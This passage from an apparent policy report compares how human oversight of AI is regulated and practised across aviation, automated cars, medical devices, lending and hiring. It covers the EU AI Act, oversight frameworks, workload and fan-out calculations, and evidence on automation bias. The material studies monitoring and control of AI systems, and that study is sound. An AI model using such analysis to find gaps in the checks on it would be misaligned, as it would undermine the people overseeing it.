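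Manufacturers use *human factors* testing, in which people like the intended users carry out the critical tasks in realistic conditions. The FDA's 2016 guidance recommends at least 15 people from each distinct user group for the final test. That is enough to find common problems. A test with 15 people has a 79% chance of showing a mistake that one user in ten makes, but only a 14% chance if one user in a hundred makes it. The guidance does not set an acceptable error rate. Manufacturers have to investigate why each serious error happened and whether a design change could prevent it.

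*Clinical evaluation* is the collection and assessment of clinical data, both before and after a device goes on sale, to verify that it is safe and performs as intended. For most diagnostic software in the EU, an independent assessment body also reviews the evidence before sale, whereas the provider of a recruitment tool under the AI Act generally assesses its own product.

Human factors testing shows whether a radiologist can operate the software and understand its flags, and clinical evaluation can show that the software finds bleeds. Yet a device could go through both without anyone measuring how often the radiologist catches the bleeds it misses. Medicine is much better equipped than recruitment to measure this, but its rules do not guarantee that anyone will.

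### Three sectors beside lending

Lending is a useful comparison because errors are harder to see and the supervisor usually has no professional licence. The AI Act treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not for every kind of credit. According to the summary in *AI Act Update* (Simon, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the Commission's draft guidelines apply the category to access to essential services such as housing and basic bank accounts, but not to premium credit cards.

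The times below for the cockpit and the car come from the aviation practice and vehicle rule described above, and those for the head scan come from the 2026 study of 375 emergency patients. The other entries are rough judgements.

| | Airliner cockpit | Automated car with a fallback user | Head-scan software | Consumer lending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to act | About 5 seconds to start responding to a collision-avoidance alert | Normally at least 10 seconds before the car starts to stop itself (Regulation No. 157) | About an hour (the radiologist's result took 71 minutes on average) | Hours or days, if the decision waits for review |
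| Reversibility | Good at cruising height, poor near the ground | Poor once a collision is close | A doctor can correct a report, but not always the harm from late treatment | The bank can reverse a refusal, but the applicant may have lost the house |
| Feedback on errors | Fast, with flight recorders and incident reports | Fast for collisions, slower for near misses | Later scans or symptoms reveal some misses | Defaults appear over months or years, wrongful refusals almost never |
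| Supervisor's qualification | Professional licence with regular checks | Ordinary driving licence | Medical licence and specialist training | Usually no individual licence |

The feedback row probably gives the best argument for separate rules. Suppose a bank receives 1,000 applications, approves 800 and sees 40 of those borrowers default. It knows 5% of its approvals went wrong. But its records would look the same whether 20 or 150 of the 200 people it refused would have repaid. A supervisor who never sees the outcome of a refusal cannot learn from it, however good the interface is.

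A lending regulator could require banks to approve a small random sample of the applicants whom the system would refuse, and see how many repay. The bank would lose money on some of these loans, but its supervisors would get feedback on the system's refusals. Aviation can't safely run the same test, because pilots would have to ignore random collision alerts. It uses simulators instead, where an instructor knows the right answer and nobody gets hurt.

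In lending, the affected person can also start the review. EU consumer credit rules that apply from 20 November 2026 give borrowers the right to ask for human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. This is sensible when the decision can wait a few days and the applicant can provide information that the software lacks, such as why a payment was late. It would not help a passenger in an automated car, who would have no time to ask for a review.

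Even if every entry in the table is correct, time, reversibility and feedback support rules for each type of task rather than each sector, because tasks within a sector can differ widely. One finalist in an EASA competition that Ryan describes is an AI system for analysing aviation safety reports. The person who checks its work has no five-second limit and in this respect is more like a loan officer than a pilot. Within medicine, insulin pumps and head scans differ about as much as two sectors do. The case for sectors depends more on who can write and enforce the rules. A body that licenses pilots can retrain or ground them, and it knows which tasks are alike.

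### What the AI Act leaves to sectoral law

Annex I of the AI Act divides product laws into two groups. For products in Section A, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, the Act applies alongside the product law. For products in Section B, such as aircraft and road vehicles, only a few of the Act's articles apply directly. These do not include Article 14 or Article 26, which requires deployers to choose competent supervisors.

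The Act's general requirements still affect Section B products. When the Commission makes new aviation rules on AI, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account without interfering with the sector's existing authorities and procedures. The Digital Omnibus, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, corrected the aviation law so that this duty covers all the relevant rules.

The bigger change in the Omnibus moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The Commission now has to write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, with a level of protection consistent with the Act, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. They have to reflect the section of the Act that includes Article 14, so the duty to design for oversight should remain in some form. Until the machinery sector has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on those made under the Act. A maker of factory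 robots could therefore follow the general draft standard on oversight even though its robots have moved to a sectoral regime.

Medical devices stayed in Section A after a political fight. The European Parliament had wanted to move every Section A product to Section B, and the Commission had separately proposed moving medical devices. The industry group DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), took the Commission's proposal as proof that AI requirements for regulated products belong in sectoral law. After the deal in May, its *AI omnibus* (2026) complained that medical technology had been left behind and estimated that the change for machinery would save a typical smaller firm up to €600,000 in duplicate compliance costs in the first year. DIGITALEUROPE represents companies that would benefit, so the figure may be high. It also covers compliance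 in general, not just oversight.

Medical devices instead got "a more limited mechanism", in the words of Mondaq's *EU AI Act omnibus provisional deal announced*. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's duties because a Section A law already protects people equally well or better. The overall level of protection may not fall. The mechanism can limit duties under Article 14 but not Article 26, so a manufacturer might get relief from the duty to design for oversight, while the hospital would still have to appoint competent supervisors.

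Deciding what counts as equal protection will be difficult. The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to design against use error, and Article 14 requires them to help users remain aware of automation bias. Pressing the wrong button is a use error in the ordinary sense, but it is less clear that the term covers a radiologist who reads the screen correctly and accepts a wrong result. If the Commission treats the two duties as equivalent, device makers may have less reason to address automation bias, which is arguably the more serious problem for diagnostic software.

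### Lessons that sectors learn separately

Critics of sectoral rules say that each sector learns the same lessons from its own accidents. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking at a phone. The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised Uber for doing too little about the complacency that automation causes. The company had also cut its test crews from two people to one. People in aviation had known for decades that humans are bad at watching a machine that almost never fails, and airlines already had two pilots checking each other.

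Defenders reply that sectors can learn from each other without sharing rules. Aviation developed *crew resource management*, which trains crews to communicate, share tasks and question each other's decisions, after accidents in which crews worked badly together. Anaesthetists adapted it for emergencies in the operating theatre without needing an aviation regulator. EASA has now adapted the same idea to teams of people and AI systems. It also asked the Asia-Pacific authorities to share questions, terms and lessons, but said that nobody had to copy one regulatory model unchanged.

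This reply works best for sectors that have strong professions. Anaesthetists have training programmes, journals and colleagues who notice when another field has solved a similar problem. Recruiters who check ranking software have much less of this. The Tempe crash is also a problem for the defenders. Public research on vigilance had shown what could go wrong long before the company put one person in the car, but the company did not act on it. A vehicle regulator with a rule on test crews could have made it act, as could a general law.

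General-purpose systems are a harder problem for the sectoral position. An office assistant that sorts referrals for a hospital and summarises loan applications for a bank belongs to no single sector. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a provider that presents such a system as suitable for almost anything, without consistently excluding high-risk uses, is responsible for a high-risk system. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the marketing promotes them. The AI Act can cover the assistant because the Act's reach does not depend on identifying in advance which sector will use it, whereas a medical device law generally applies only if the maker intends a medical purpose.

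Sectoral regulators can still control how a system is used. A health regulator can tell hospitals who must check referrals, and a banking regulator can do the same for loans. The European Commission notes that an organisation can take on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. But a hospital that takes on those duties may be unable to fulfil them, because it cannot redesign the model or, in many cases, the screen where its staff must spot errors.

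## The case for a common method with local content

A hospital and a bank that use the same automated office assistant both need to ask whom a mistake could harm, who would notice it, how long that person would have to respond, and what they could do. The answers will differ, and each organisation will need its own experts to work them out, but supporters of a common method think the questions can stay the same.

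### What every supervisor needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk, and work out what a person needs in order to achieve it. They arrive at four conditions:

- *Causal power*: the supervisor can really change the system or its effects.
- *Epistemic access*: the supervisor knows enough about the situation, including that a risk is present and what would reduce it.
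- *Self-control*: the supervisor can choose any of the available actions and carry it through.
- *Fitting intentions*: the supervisor wants to reduce the risk, while giving suitable weight to the interests of users and others.

A supervisor needs all four, so oversight can fail if even one is missing. Suppose a university uses software to rank applicants and asks an admissions officer to oversee it. If the officer can change a ranking but the admissions committee always works from the original list, the officer has no causal power. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option and give a broken stop button as another example. If the officer sees only the final scores, they lack epistemic access, because they cannot tell when the software has misread a foreign transcript.

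Self-control can fail even in a well-informed person with real authority. An officer on their two-hundredth file of the day may be unable to concentrate. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, a job so dull that a normal person's mind will wander. Finally, a racist officer could meet the other three conditions and use their knowledge, authority and self-control to lower the ranking of applicants of colour whom the software had ranked highly.

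The conditions are useful because each gap needs a different remedy. Training might help an officer who misreads the scores, but not one whom the committee ignores. Some features of a job affect several conditions at once. Time pressure can keep a supervisor from understanding a warning, and it also removes their causal power if the override is available for only a split second. Accountability can help or harm oversight. An officer who expects to explain their decisions may check more carefully, but one who has to file a report after every override may stop overriding.

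Sterz and colleagues also use the conditions to look for gaps in Article 14 of the AI Act. The article covers interpreting a system's output but does not mention its input, which the officer needs to see to catch a misread transcript. It also barely covers the condition of fitting intentions, since the law mostly regulates what people do.

These conditions probably hold in every sector, but partly because they are close to true by definition. A person who can prevent a harm, knows how, is able to act and wants to will usually prevent it. Sterz and colleagues leave open the harder question of how much power or knowledge is enough for a particular job.

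### Two layers and a loop

Gaube and colleagues try to turn such conditions into steps that an organisation can follow. Their framework grew out of a summer 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, reports on the discussions among the seminar's 29 participants, who came from computer science, psychology, philosophy and law.

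Gaube and colleagues separate the *task layer* from the *oversight layer*. The task layer contains the work, the AI system, the people who use it and the rules they work under. The oversight layer contains the job of overseeing that work, any tools that help with it, the people assigned to it and the rules they work under. One person can have a role in both layers.

The oversight layer usually needs to have at least three parts:

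- *Real-time oversight* deals with single outputs before they cause harm, as when a radiologist corrects one patient's report.
- *Systemic oversight* deals with patterns over many cases. A system designer notices that accuracy is drifting and retrains the software.
- *Compliance oversight* enforces legal and contractual duties. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

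In each part, people go through the same loop of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening. The radiologist sees a flag that does not match the scan, judges that it could lead to unnecessary treatment, decides to override it and changes the report. A clinical safety officer may notice that false flags are becoming more common. After considering the effect on patients, a governance committee decides to restrict the software to certain groups, and the clinical lead suspends it for the others and tells the vendor. People may also decide to do nothing. Whatever they decide changes the task layer, so they have to keep monitoring. They can also pass a problem on when they cannot fix it themselves, as when a radiologist can override the software but cannot retrain it.

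The loop works only if five preconditions are met. Three concern monitoring, which Gaube and colleagues treat as a problem of signal detection (telling signs of trouble from harmless variation). The relevant information must be available in time, and the supervisor must be able to notice it and must interpret it correctly. The other two concern intervention. The supervisor must be able to act, which takes authority, skill, willingness and coordination with colleagues. An intervention that addresses the risk must also be workable at that moment. A finance department could meet the first four preconditions and still fail the fifth if it notices a fraudulent payment after the bank has sent the money abroad.

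### Hiring and insulin in the same template

Gaube and colleagues turned the framework into a template and filled it in for hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Hiring and insulin delivery make a good comparison because they have little in common.

In the hiring case, applicants record video answers to interview questions. Software transcribes the answers and scores each applicant's fit for the job from 0 to 100%, based on training with 1,000 earlier applicants. A hiring manager uses the scores to decide whom to invite to an interview. In the insulin case, a sensor measures the glucose level of a person with type 1 diabetes. An algorithm predicts how the level will change and adjusts a pump's background flow of insulin, often while the person is asleep. The person still has to request insulin for meals.

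The table summarises the main entries. The last column is an assessment of whether someone could copy an entry from one case to the other.

| | Hiring | Automated insulin delivery | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main risk | Unfairly low scores for some applicants or groups | Severe low blood sugar, or ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood) | No |
| Typical fault | Poor sound causes transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English | The sensor misreads, the wireless link drops or the prediction is wrong | Partly: bad input leads to a bad output |
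| Real-time supervisor | Hiring manager | The patient, sometimes a parent or school nurse | No |
| What they monitor | Transcription errors, sound quality, accents and dialects | Glucose trend, insulin still active in the body, symptoms such as shakiness | No |
| How often | For each applicant | Several times an hour | No |
| What they do about a bad output | Ignore the score and assess the applicant themselves | Check with a finger-prick test, give a dose by hand or change the target | Partly: they stop relying on the output |
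| Who can stop the system | A technician or a compliance officer | The patient | No |
| Systemic oversight | The technician compares scores and fairness measures across groups | Clinicians, engineers and data scientists look for patterns, with routine clinical reviews every quarter | Yes, in outline |
| Compliance oversight | Officers judge whether reported problems are fairness problems | No entry | Cannot be compared |

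The row headings and a few principles carry over easily. In both cases, the real-time supervisor can compare the output with evidence that did not come from the algorithm, such as the recorded interview or the patient's own symptoms. Both also need someone to review many cases together, because a hundred low scores for non-native speakers suggest a fault even if any one of them could be fair.

Almost all the specifics have to change from sector to sector, including who may stop the system. A patient cannot wait in the middle of the night for a technician to stop it. But it makes sense that a manager who doubts the score for one video can only ignore that score, because one such doubt is a poor reason to stop scoring everyone.

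The largest difference may be who suffers from a mistake. The patient supervises their own treatment and has every reason to want it safe. The rejected applicant has no part in the oversight, and the hiring manager is responsible for filling the job quickly. Sterz and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind, in which an HR manager must correct unfairness but also invite only the best candidates. If the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable on paper, the manager cannot do both.

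The supervisor's legal position differs too. At the seminar, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg pointed out that the AI Act does not require private end users to carry out oversight. Naming the patient as the real-time supervisor therefore shows who does the work but does not legally oblige them to do it. A clinic that fills in the template this way still has to consider what happens when the patient is ill, asleep or a young child.

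### The time budget

A common method can include quantities as well as questions. The simplest is a time budget, in which the total time needed to notice a problem, decide what to do and do it must be less than the time left before the harm occurs.

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (2007) applies this idea to fires in nuclear power plants, where operators may have to leave the control room and work equipment by hand. The available time runs from the first cue that an action is needed to the moment when harm occurs if nobody acts. Operators need part of that time to diagnose the problem and decide what to do, and part to carry out the action. Carrying it out includes fetching equipment, walking to the right place and checking that the action worked, which are easy to leave out of a plan.

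The Commission also distinguishes a feasible action from a reliable one. If a crew finishes in time in one attempt out of three, the action is feasible but not necessarily reliable. To be reliable, different crews must succeed at it at a high rate under somewhat varying conditions. The guidance therefore stresses timed demonstrations in which people perform as much of the task as possible. In 2004, the Commission also asked a panel of experts how much spare time to allow.

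The same calculation works for insulin delivery. Suppose an alarm sounds 20 minutes before a child's blood sugar becomes dangerously low. The parent takes five minutes to wake up and reach the child, two to check the reading and three to give some sugar, which then takes 15 minutes to work. The total is 25 minutes, so the sugar works five minutes too late even though the parent did everything within ten. An earlier alarm would solve the problem, and a pump that stops the insulin automatically might too.

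An organisation needs to know how much work reaches each reviewer, as well as how much time is available for a single case. If a hiring manager takes 15 minutes to check each application and invitations go out in ten working days, there is ample time for one check. But 600 applications would take 150 hours, or 20 working days of seven and a half hours, so the manager could check only half of them before the deadline.

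### How many systems one person can supervise

Researchers who study robots have a measure for this called *fan-out*, the number of robots that one person can operate at once. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out* (2004), proposed a formula:

*fan-out = activity time ÷ interaction time*

Activity time is how long a robot works effectively after a command, and interaction time is how long a person needs to deal with it. A moving car can hardly be left alone, so the two times are nearly equal and one person can drive only one car. A factory robot may run for months after a day of setup, so its fan-out, the number of robots one person can operate, is very high.

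The interaction time includes working out which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving the problem and giving the command. Olsen and Wood expected the first two parts to take longer as the number of robots grows, so an interaction time measured with two robots is likely to be too low for twenty. At some point, adding robots gains nothing because the person has no attention left for them.

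Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the time a vehicle spends waiting for help. Their formula uses *neglect time*, which is how long a vehicle can run acceptably without attention:

*fan-out = neglect time ÷ (interaction time + waiting time) + 1*

The new UN rules set no maximum number of automated vehicles for a remote assistant. Suppose each car runs for 20 minutes on average before it needs two minutes of help. With no waiting, one assistant could handle 20 ÷ 2 + 1 = 11 cars, but would never have a free moment, because each car needs help for two minutes out of every 22. Cummings and Mitchell cite studies in which operators performed significantly worse when they were busy more than 70% of the time, which would limit the assistant to seven cars. If cars wait two minutes on average before the assistant starts to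 help, the first calculation becomes 20 ÷ (2 + 2) + 1 = 6 cars.

Even these lower figures are averages. With seven cars whose problems arise independently, two or more would need help at the same moment about 13% of the time. Heavy snow could stop all seven at once. Whether the wait for help is acceptable depends on where the cars stop, since a minute's wait is more dangerous on a motorway than in a car park. The Dagstuhl group on autonomous driving, whose discussion Langer and colleagues summarise, therefore left time-critical decisions to the vehicle and had it refer other critical situations to the remote supervisor.

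Cummings and Mitchell also tested how much waiting matters. Twelve people each supervised four simulated military drones with one of four levels of computer support. Including the waits reduced the predicted number of drones per person by 36% to 67%. Most of the waiting happened because people had not realised that a drone needed them, and a smaller part because they were busy with another one. The reduction was still 36% at the highest level of support, where the computer armed and fired weapons unless the person vetoed it within 30 seconds. Suggestions for avoiding future busy periods backfired, because people who received them became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and lost track of the drones. The percentages are rough because there were only three people at each level, and Cummings and Mitchell advise caution about applying specific results to other domains.

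More recent figures show how much the answer depends on the setting and the task. *FleetScape* (2026) used fan-out to choose fleet sizes for a study of drone pilots. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. About half of these occasions were take-offs, which took roughly five seconds of the pilot's time, and the rest took 38 or 51 seconds. These timings imply a fan-out of between 9 and 12 drones. In *Reverse to Advance* (2026), a robot practised several manual tasks and a person occasionally stepped in. The robot needed 21 seconds of help in 2,472 seconds on one task and 42 seconds in 1,365 on another. Dividing total time by help time gives about 118 robots per person for the first task and 32 for the second. The paper estimates that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but warns that such averages put no limit on simultaneous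 alerts or waiting times.

Fan-out is less useful when a system fails without visible signs. In Olsen and Wood's simple robot world, a robot that meets an obstacle stops, so anyone can see that it needs help. But an unfair hiring score looks the same as a fair one, so hiring software might seem to run for months without needing attention, and have an enormous fan-out, only because nobody had noticed its mistakes. A better measure for such systems is how many outputs a person can properly check in a day.

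### Whether the method is general only because it is abstract

Gaube and colleagues report that they applied the template to the four cases "to test feasibility and practical value". Teams of co-authors who knew each field filled it in and found that it helped them think about who was responsible for what. This is evidence that the template is usable, but not that it reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues define oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm less likely or less severe, and none of the four cases measured that. A fairer test would have some employers design their oversight with the template and others in their usual way, then compare how many suitable applicants each group wrongly rejects.

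A sceptic could also object that the framework fits every sector because it is so general. Monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening describe a lifeguard's work, but that list would not teach anyone lifesaving. Sterz and colleagues respond to the same complaint about their four conditions by saying that the vagueness is intentional, because the same knowledge or power can be enough in one setting and too little in another. Still, they concede that abstractness is a problem for their account, as it is for the AI Act, and that applying the account to complex cases takes people with extensive expertise in the task.

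Filling in the template exposed problems that people might otherwise have missed. In the hiring case, writing down the roles and decision thresholds showed that two designated overseers could each leave a problem to the other. A manager who sees a garbled transcript might assume that the technician's dashboard will catch the problem, while a technician who sees a small shift in the scores might assume that managers are already ignoring the bad ones. The air traffic control case also lists unclear responsibilities, between controllers and their supervisors, as a way for oversight to fail. The same questions turned up a similar weakness in two very different fields, which is a point in favour of a common method.

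It is hard to tell how much the template helped, because an ordinary meeting about who does what might have found the same problem. The published hiring case also does not show a solution. It names three kinds of overseer, who are all meant to intervene according to their training, duties and "own discretion", and it does not list diffuse responsibility among the risks. It has no entry for the overseers' authority or intentions, although the template suggests both. An entry on intentions might have drawn attention to the manager's conflict between speed and fairness. Gaube and colleagues let users leave out points that do not suit their case, which keeps the template flexible but also lets an organisation skip points it finds awkward.

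The method probably adds least in fields that already have strong habits of oversight. According to the air traffic control case, oversight there is almost never infeasible, and many organisations have basic backup systems that let every aircraft land safely if the main system fails. Recruiters have much less to build on, so a list of questions could help them more, but they may also find the questions harder to answer. The hiring group at Dagstuhl struggled to define a "safe state" for a system that does not work in real time, and the legal group concluded that any threshold for "sufficient" oversight requires a normative judgement.

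The time budget and the workload calculation answer the objection that a common method is empty better than the template does, because an oversight arrangement can fail them. In the hypothetical benefits office, one official approves 300 automated decisions a day, with a minute and a half for each. If timed trials show that a proper check takes six minutes, the official can do only 75 a day. The office then has to appoint four officials, slow down the system or admit that it is checking only a quarter of the decisions. Someone who knows social aid still has to decide what a proper check includes.

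## The case that human oversight fails in every sector

Even if the benefits office appoints its four officials and gives them six minutes for every decision, sceptics expect them to miss many wrongful refusals and overturn some correct decisions. Sceptics think people are generally poor at telling when an automated system is wrong, so a better specification won't help much, whether it comes from a general law or a sector's own regulator.

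### Green's two objections

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and manuals. They cover tools such as the risk scores that judges consult when deciding whom to release before trial. Green uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement at the moment the algorithm produces a particular output, so his criticism does not extend to audits or to later reviews of many cases.

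He found three approaches in the documents. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as EU data protection law does. Fourteen emphasise that a person has discretion to depart from the output, and seven require the person's input to be "meaningful".

Green first objects that the evidence supports none of these approaches. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by adding someone who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people use it well, and Green cites cases where they did not. Police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct about three times as often as they were. Judges in several US jurisdictions, by contrast, often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. According to the documents, meaningful input requires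 people to understand the system and weigh all the relevant information, but automation bias has persisted in studies even after training and explicit instructions to verify the output.

The second objection is that oversight policies make flawed systems look safe. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular because there is no reason to use the score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and if it is allowed to, the court should have asked whether it was good enough.

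Green sees a similar confusion in official guidance that treats frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign of rubber-stamping. As with the police tool in Durham, frequent agreement may only mean that the tool is usually right, in which case pressing people to disagree more often would probably cause mistakes. If a tool needs frequent overrides, he recommends improving it or no longer using it.

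In *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, Laux (2023) cites research in which people initially trusted an AI system more if they were told that a human was in the loop. This extra trust is misplaced if the human cannot catch errors.

Part of Green's case is a political argument about which systems should exist, so experiments on how well supervisors catch errors cannot settle it. Someone who objects to police facial recognition because it expands surveillance would still object if a supervisor corrected every false match. Green even worries that better oversight would make such systems harder to oppose.

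### Who takes the blame

Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how a supervisor with limited control over an automated system can take the blame for an accident, which protects the system and the people who designed and managed it. The title compares the supervisor to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver.

One of her examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Workers clearing a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut down automatically, but a relief valve then jammed open and cooling water drained out. The backup supply could not get through because someone had left valves closed after a test two days earlier and no indicator in the control room showed their position. Misleading readings convinced the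 operators there was too much water, so they shut off the remaining pumps.

Within two weeks, the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. She objects that public blame fell on them even though the control room's designers had not given them the information they needed and managers had let the clogged pipe cause trouble for weeks.

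Green describes a similar case in Detroit, where police arrested a Black man because of an incorrect facial recognition match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the people who chose to use such a system were more responsible than the detective.

Both cases suggest that an employer may have little reason to care whether supervisors miss errors, though neither shows how often they do. If the official in the benefits office will take the blame for a wrongful refusal, the managers who set the official's workload have less to lose by setting it too high.

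### Failures in several sectors

The EDPS lists twelve assumptions about oversight that it considers wrong. Two are about the technology, such as the assumption that a system will hand over to a person when it meets an unusual case. Seven are about how people and systems interact, such as the assumption that a person and a machine together do better than either alone. The other three are that supervisors know what to do, can do it and have the right intentions. The EDPS gives a real case for each assumption, and six of the cases come from very different fields.

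| Case | Field | What went wrong with the oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Profiling of job seekers in Poland, 2014–2019 | Employment services | Advisers had heavy workloads and too little training, and some managers discouraged or banned overrides |
| Algorithm for standardising exam grades in the UK, 2020 | Education | The external advisory group had no power to change the algorithm |
| Robodebt in Australia, 2016–2019 | Welfare | Performance targets rewarded staff for issuing many debt notices, not accurate ones |
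| Boeing 737 MAX crashes, 2018 and 2019 | Aviation | Pilots had too little information and training about software that pushed the nose down |
| IBM Watson for Oncology | Medicine | Many doctors lacked the time, tools or understanding to challenge unsafe advice |
| Risk scores for partner violence in the Basque Country, since 2010 | Criminal justice | Judges and police often lacked the training to interpret the scores |

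Aviation and medicine both have strong regulators and licensed professionals, so their presence on this list is a problem for people who favour sectoral rules. But the EDPS chose these cases because something had gone wrong, so they are not evidence of how often oversight fails. Successful oversight, such as an adviser correcting a bad classification, is rarely reported. The causes of the failures are also fairly specific, and an employer could fix several of them. The EDPS reaches the same conclusion and recommends measures such as more time for review and better working conditions.

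The loss of skill may be a harder cause to fix. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) applies Bainbridge's point that unused skills fade to people who supervise AI, which now does the work that used to keep them in practice. If that is right, a supervisor who does well in the first year may do worse in the fifth.

### An experiment in hiring and lending

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested human decisions made with AI advice in two sectors, hiring and lending. The study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), began with 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany, who acted as applicants. As a stand-in for job performance, they added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. They also decided how much to repay a lender whose 100 points had grown to 300, which represented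 repaying a loan.

The researchers then trained software to predict who would do well. A "fair" version used age, education, income and a score for motivation and self-confidence. A "generic" version also used gender and nationality, and it favoured men and Germans.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals, half from human resources and half from banking, each made 12 choices between two applicants. Of these, 460 had no AI advice, 474 had the fair version and 477 had the generic one. Those with advice saw a grade for each applicant and how each characteristic affected it. The researchers told people with the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals' pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed.

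They followed even the strongest recommendations only 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes*, a conference abstract, gives 55% as the rate for AI advice in general, but in the full report that figure applies to the pairs with the largest difference in grades.) They were no more likely to follow the fair version than the generic one.

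The table compares the applicants whom people chose with those whom the AI recommended.

| Average result | Lending (points repaid) | Hiring (correct sums) |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Chosen with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
| Chosen with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Recommended by the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Without AI, the professionals did about as well as if they had picked applicants at random. AI advice did not improve their results in either sector, though they would have done better by simply accepting it.

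Oversight did not prevent discrimination either. Without AI advice, the professionals tended to favour women and Germans. The generic AI shifted their choices towards men and further towards Germans. The report's summary calls the result a bias against women, while its detailed analysis describes a reduced bias against men. The shift was clearest among male professionals, who went from favouring women to favouring men. The fair AI removed the overall bias against men, but German professionals who used it still favoured German applicants. The professionals therefore failed to correct some of the generic AI's bias and added some of their own when they used the fair AI.

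The two sectors differed more in people's attitudes and starting biases than in whether oversight worked. Human resources professionals reported more reliance on the AI than bankers did, and they rated it fairer and more accurate. But self-reported reliance did not predict whether people followed the AI's advice. Without AI, the bankers did not discriminate by gender, nationality or age, and they gave more weight to income, which the human resources professionals ignored.

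*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a 2024 conference paper, reports *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a system's advice even when following it would give better results. This finding counts against human oversight, but the problem is different from the usual one of rubber-stamping. The AI Act explicitly mentions automation bias but not the opposite tendency. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of singling out automation bias. Training the professionals in the 2024 study to be more suspicious of AI could have made their choices worse.

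The stakes were also tiny. Following the generic AI would have earned the average banker about 43 cents more and the average human resources professional about 84 cents. The AI's advantage may also be inflated, because the researchers trained it on the same 528 people the professionals later chose between.

More importantly, the professionals' task was to pick the applicant who would perform best, not to prevent discrimination. In later interviews, 13 of them generally put their employer's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The experiment is therefore good evidence that adding a human does not by itself make decisions fairer, but weaker evidence about a trained supervisor whose job is to look for unfair recommendations.

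### Why a very reliable system is hard to supervise

Psychologists, including Rieger and colleagues (2025), have studied why people working with very reliable decision aids can perform below what is possible for the two together. Simple arithmetic shows part of the problem. Suppose a system answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly, a person answers 80 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree on 23 questions, with the system right on 19 of those and the person right on four.

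If the person overrides the system whenever they disagree, accuracy falls from 95% to 80%, and if they never override it, accuracy stays at 95%. In 100 cases, the two disagree on 23, and the person is right about four of those. Together they could reach 99%, but only if the person can tell which four. As the system improves, there are fewer errors to find and a larger share of the person's objections are wrong.

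*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks, while results for creating content were more promising. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, but adding a person tended to make the results worse when the AI was better.

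These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they mostly tested systems much weaker than today's. If the pattern still holds, progress in AI should make it harder for people to add accuracy, because AI will make better decisions than people in more tasks. The Joint Research Centre's later results fit this pattern.

However, average accuracy is an incomplete measure of oversight, whose purpose is to prevent harm. A nurse who wrongly questions ten safe insulin doses but stops a fatal one saves a life while lowering the system's average accuracy. In an experiment that weights all errors equally, the nurse's oversight would count as a failure.

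### Agents that take many fast steps

An AI agent pursues a goal through a series of actions, such as searching files, writing code and running it. Passi (2025) argues that agents worsen the oversight problem when they take many steps quickly.

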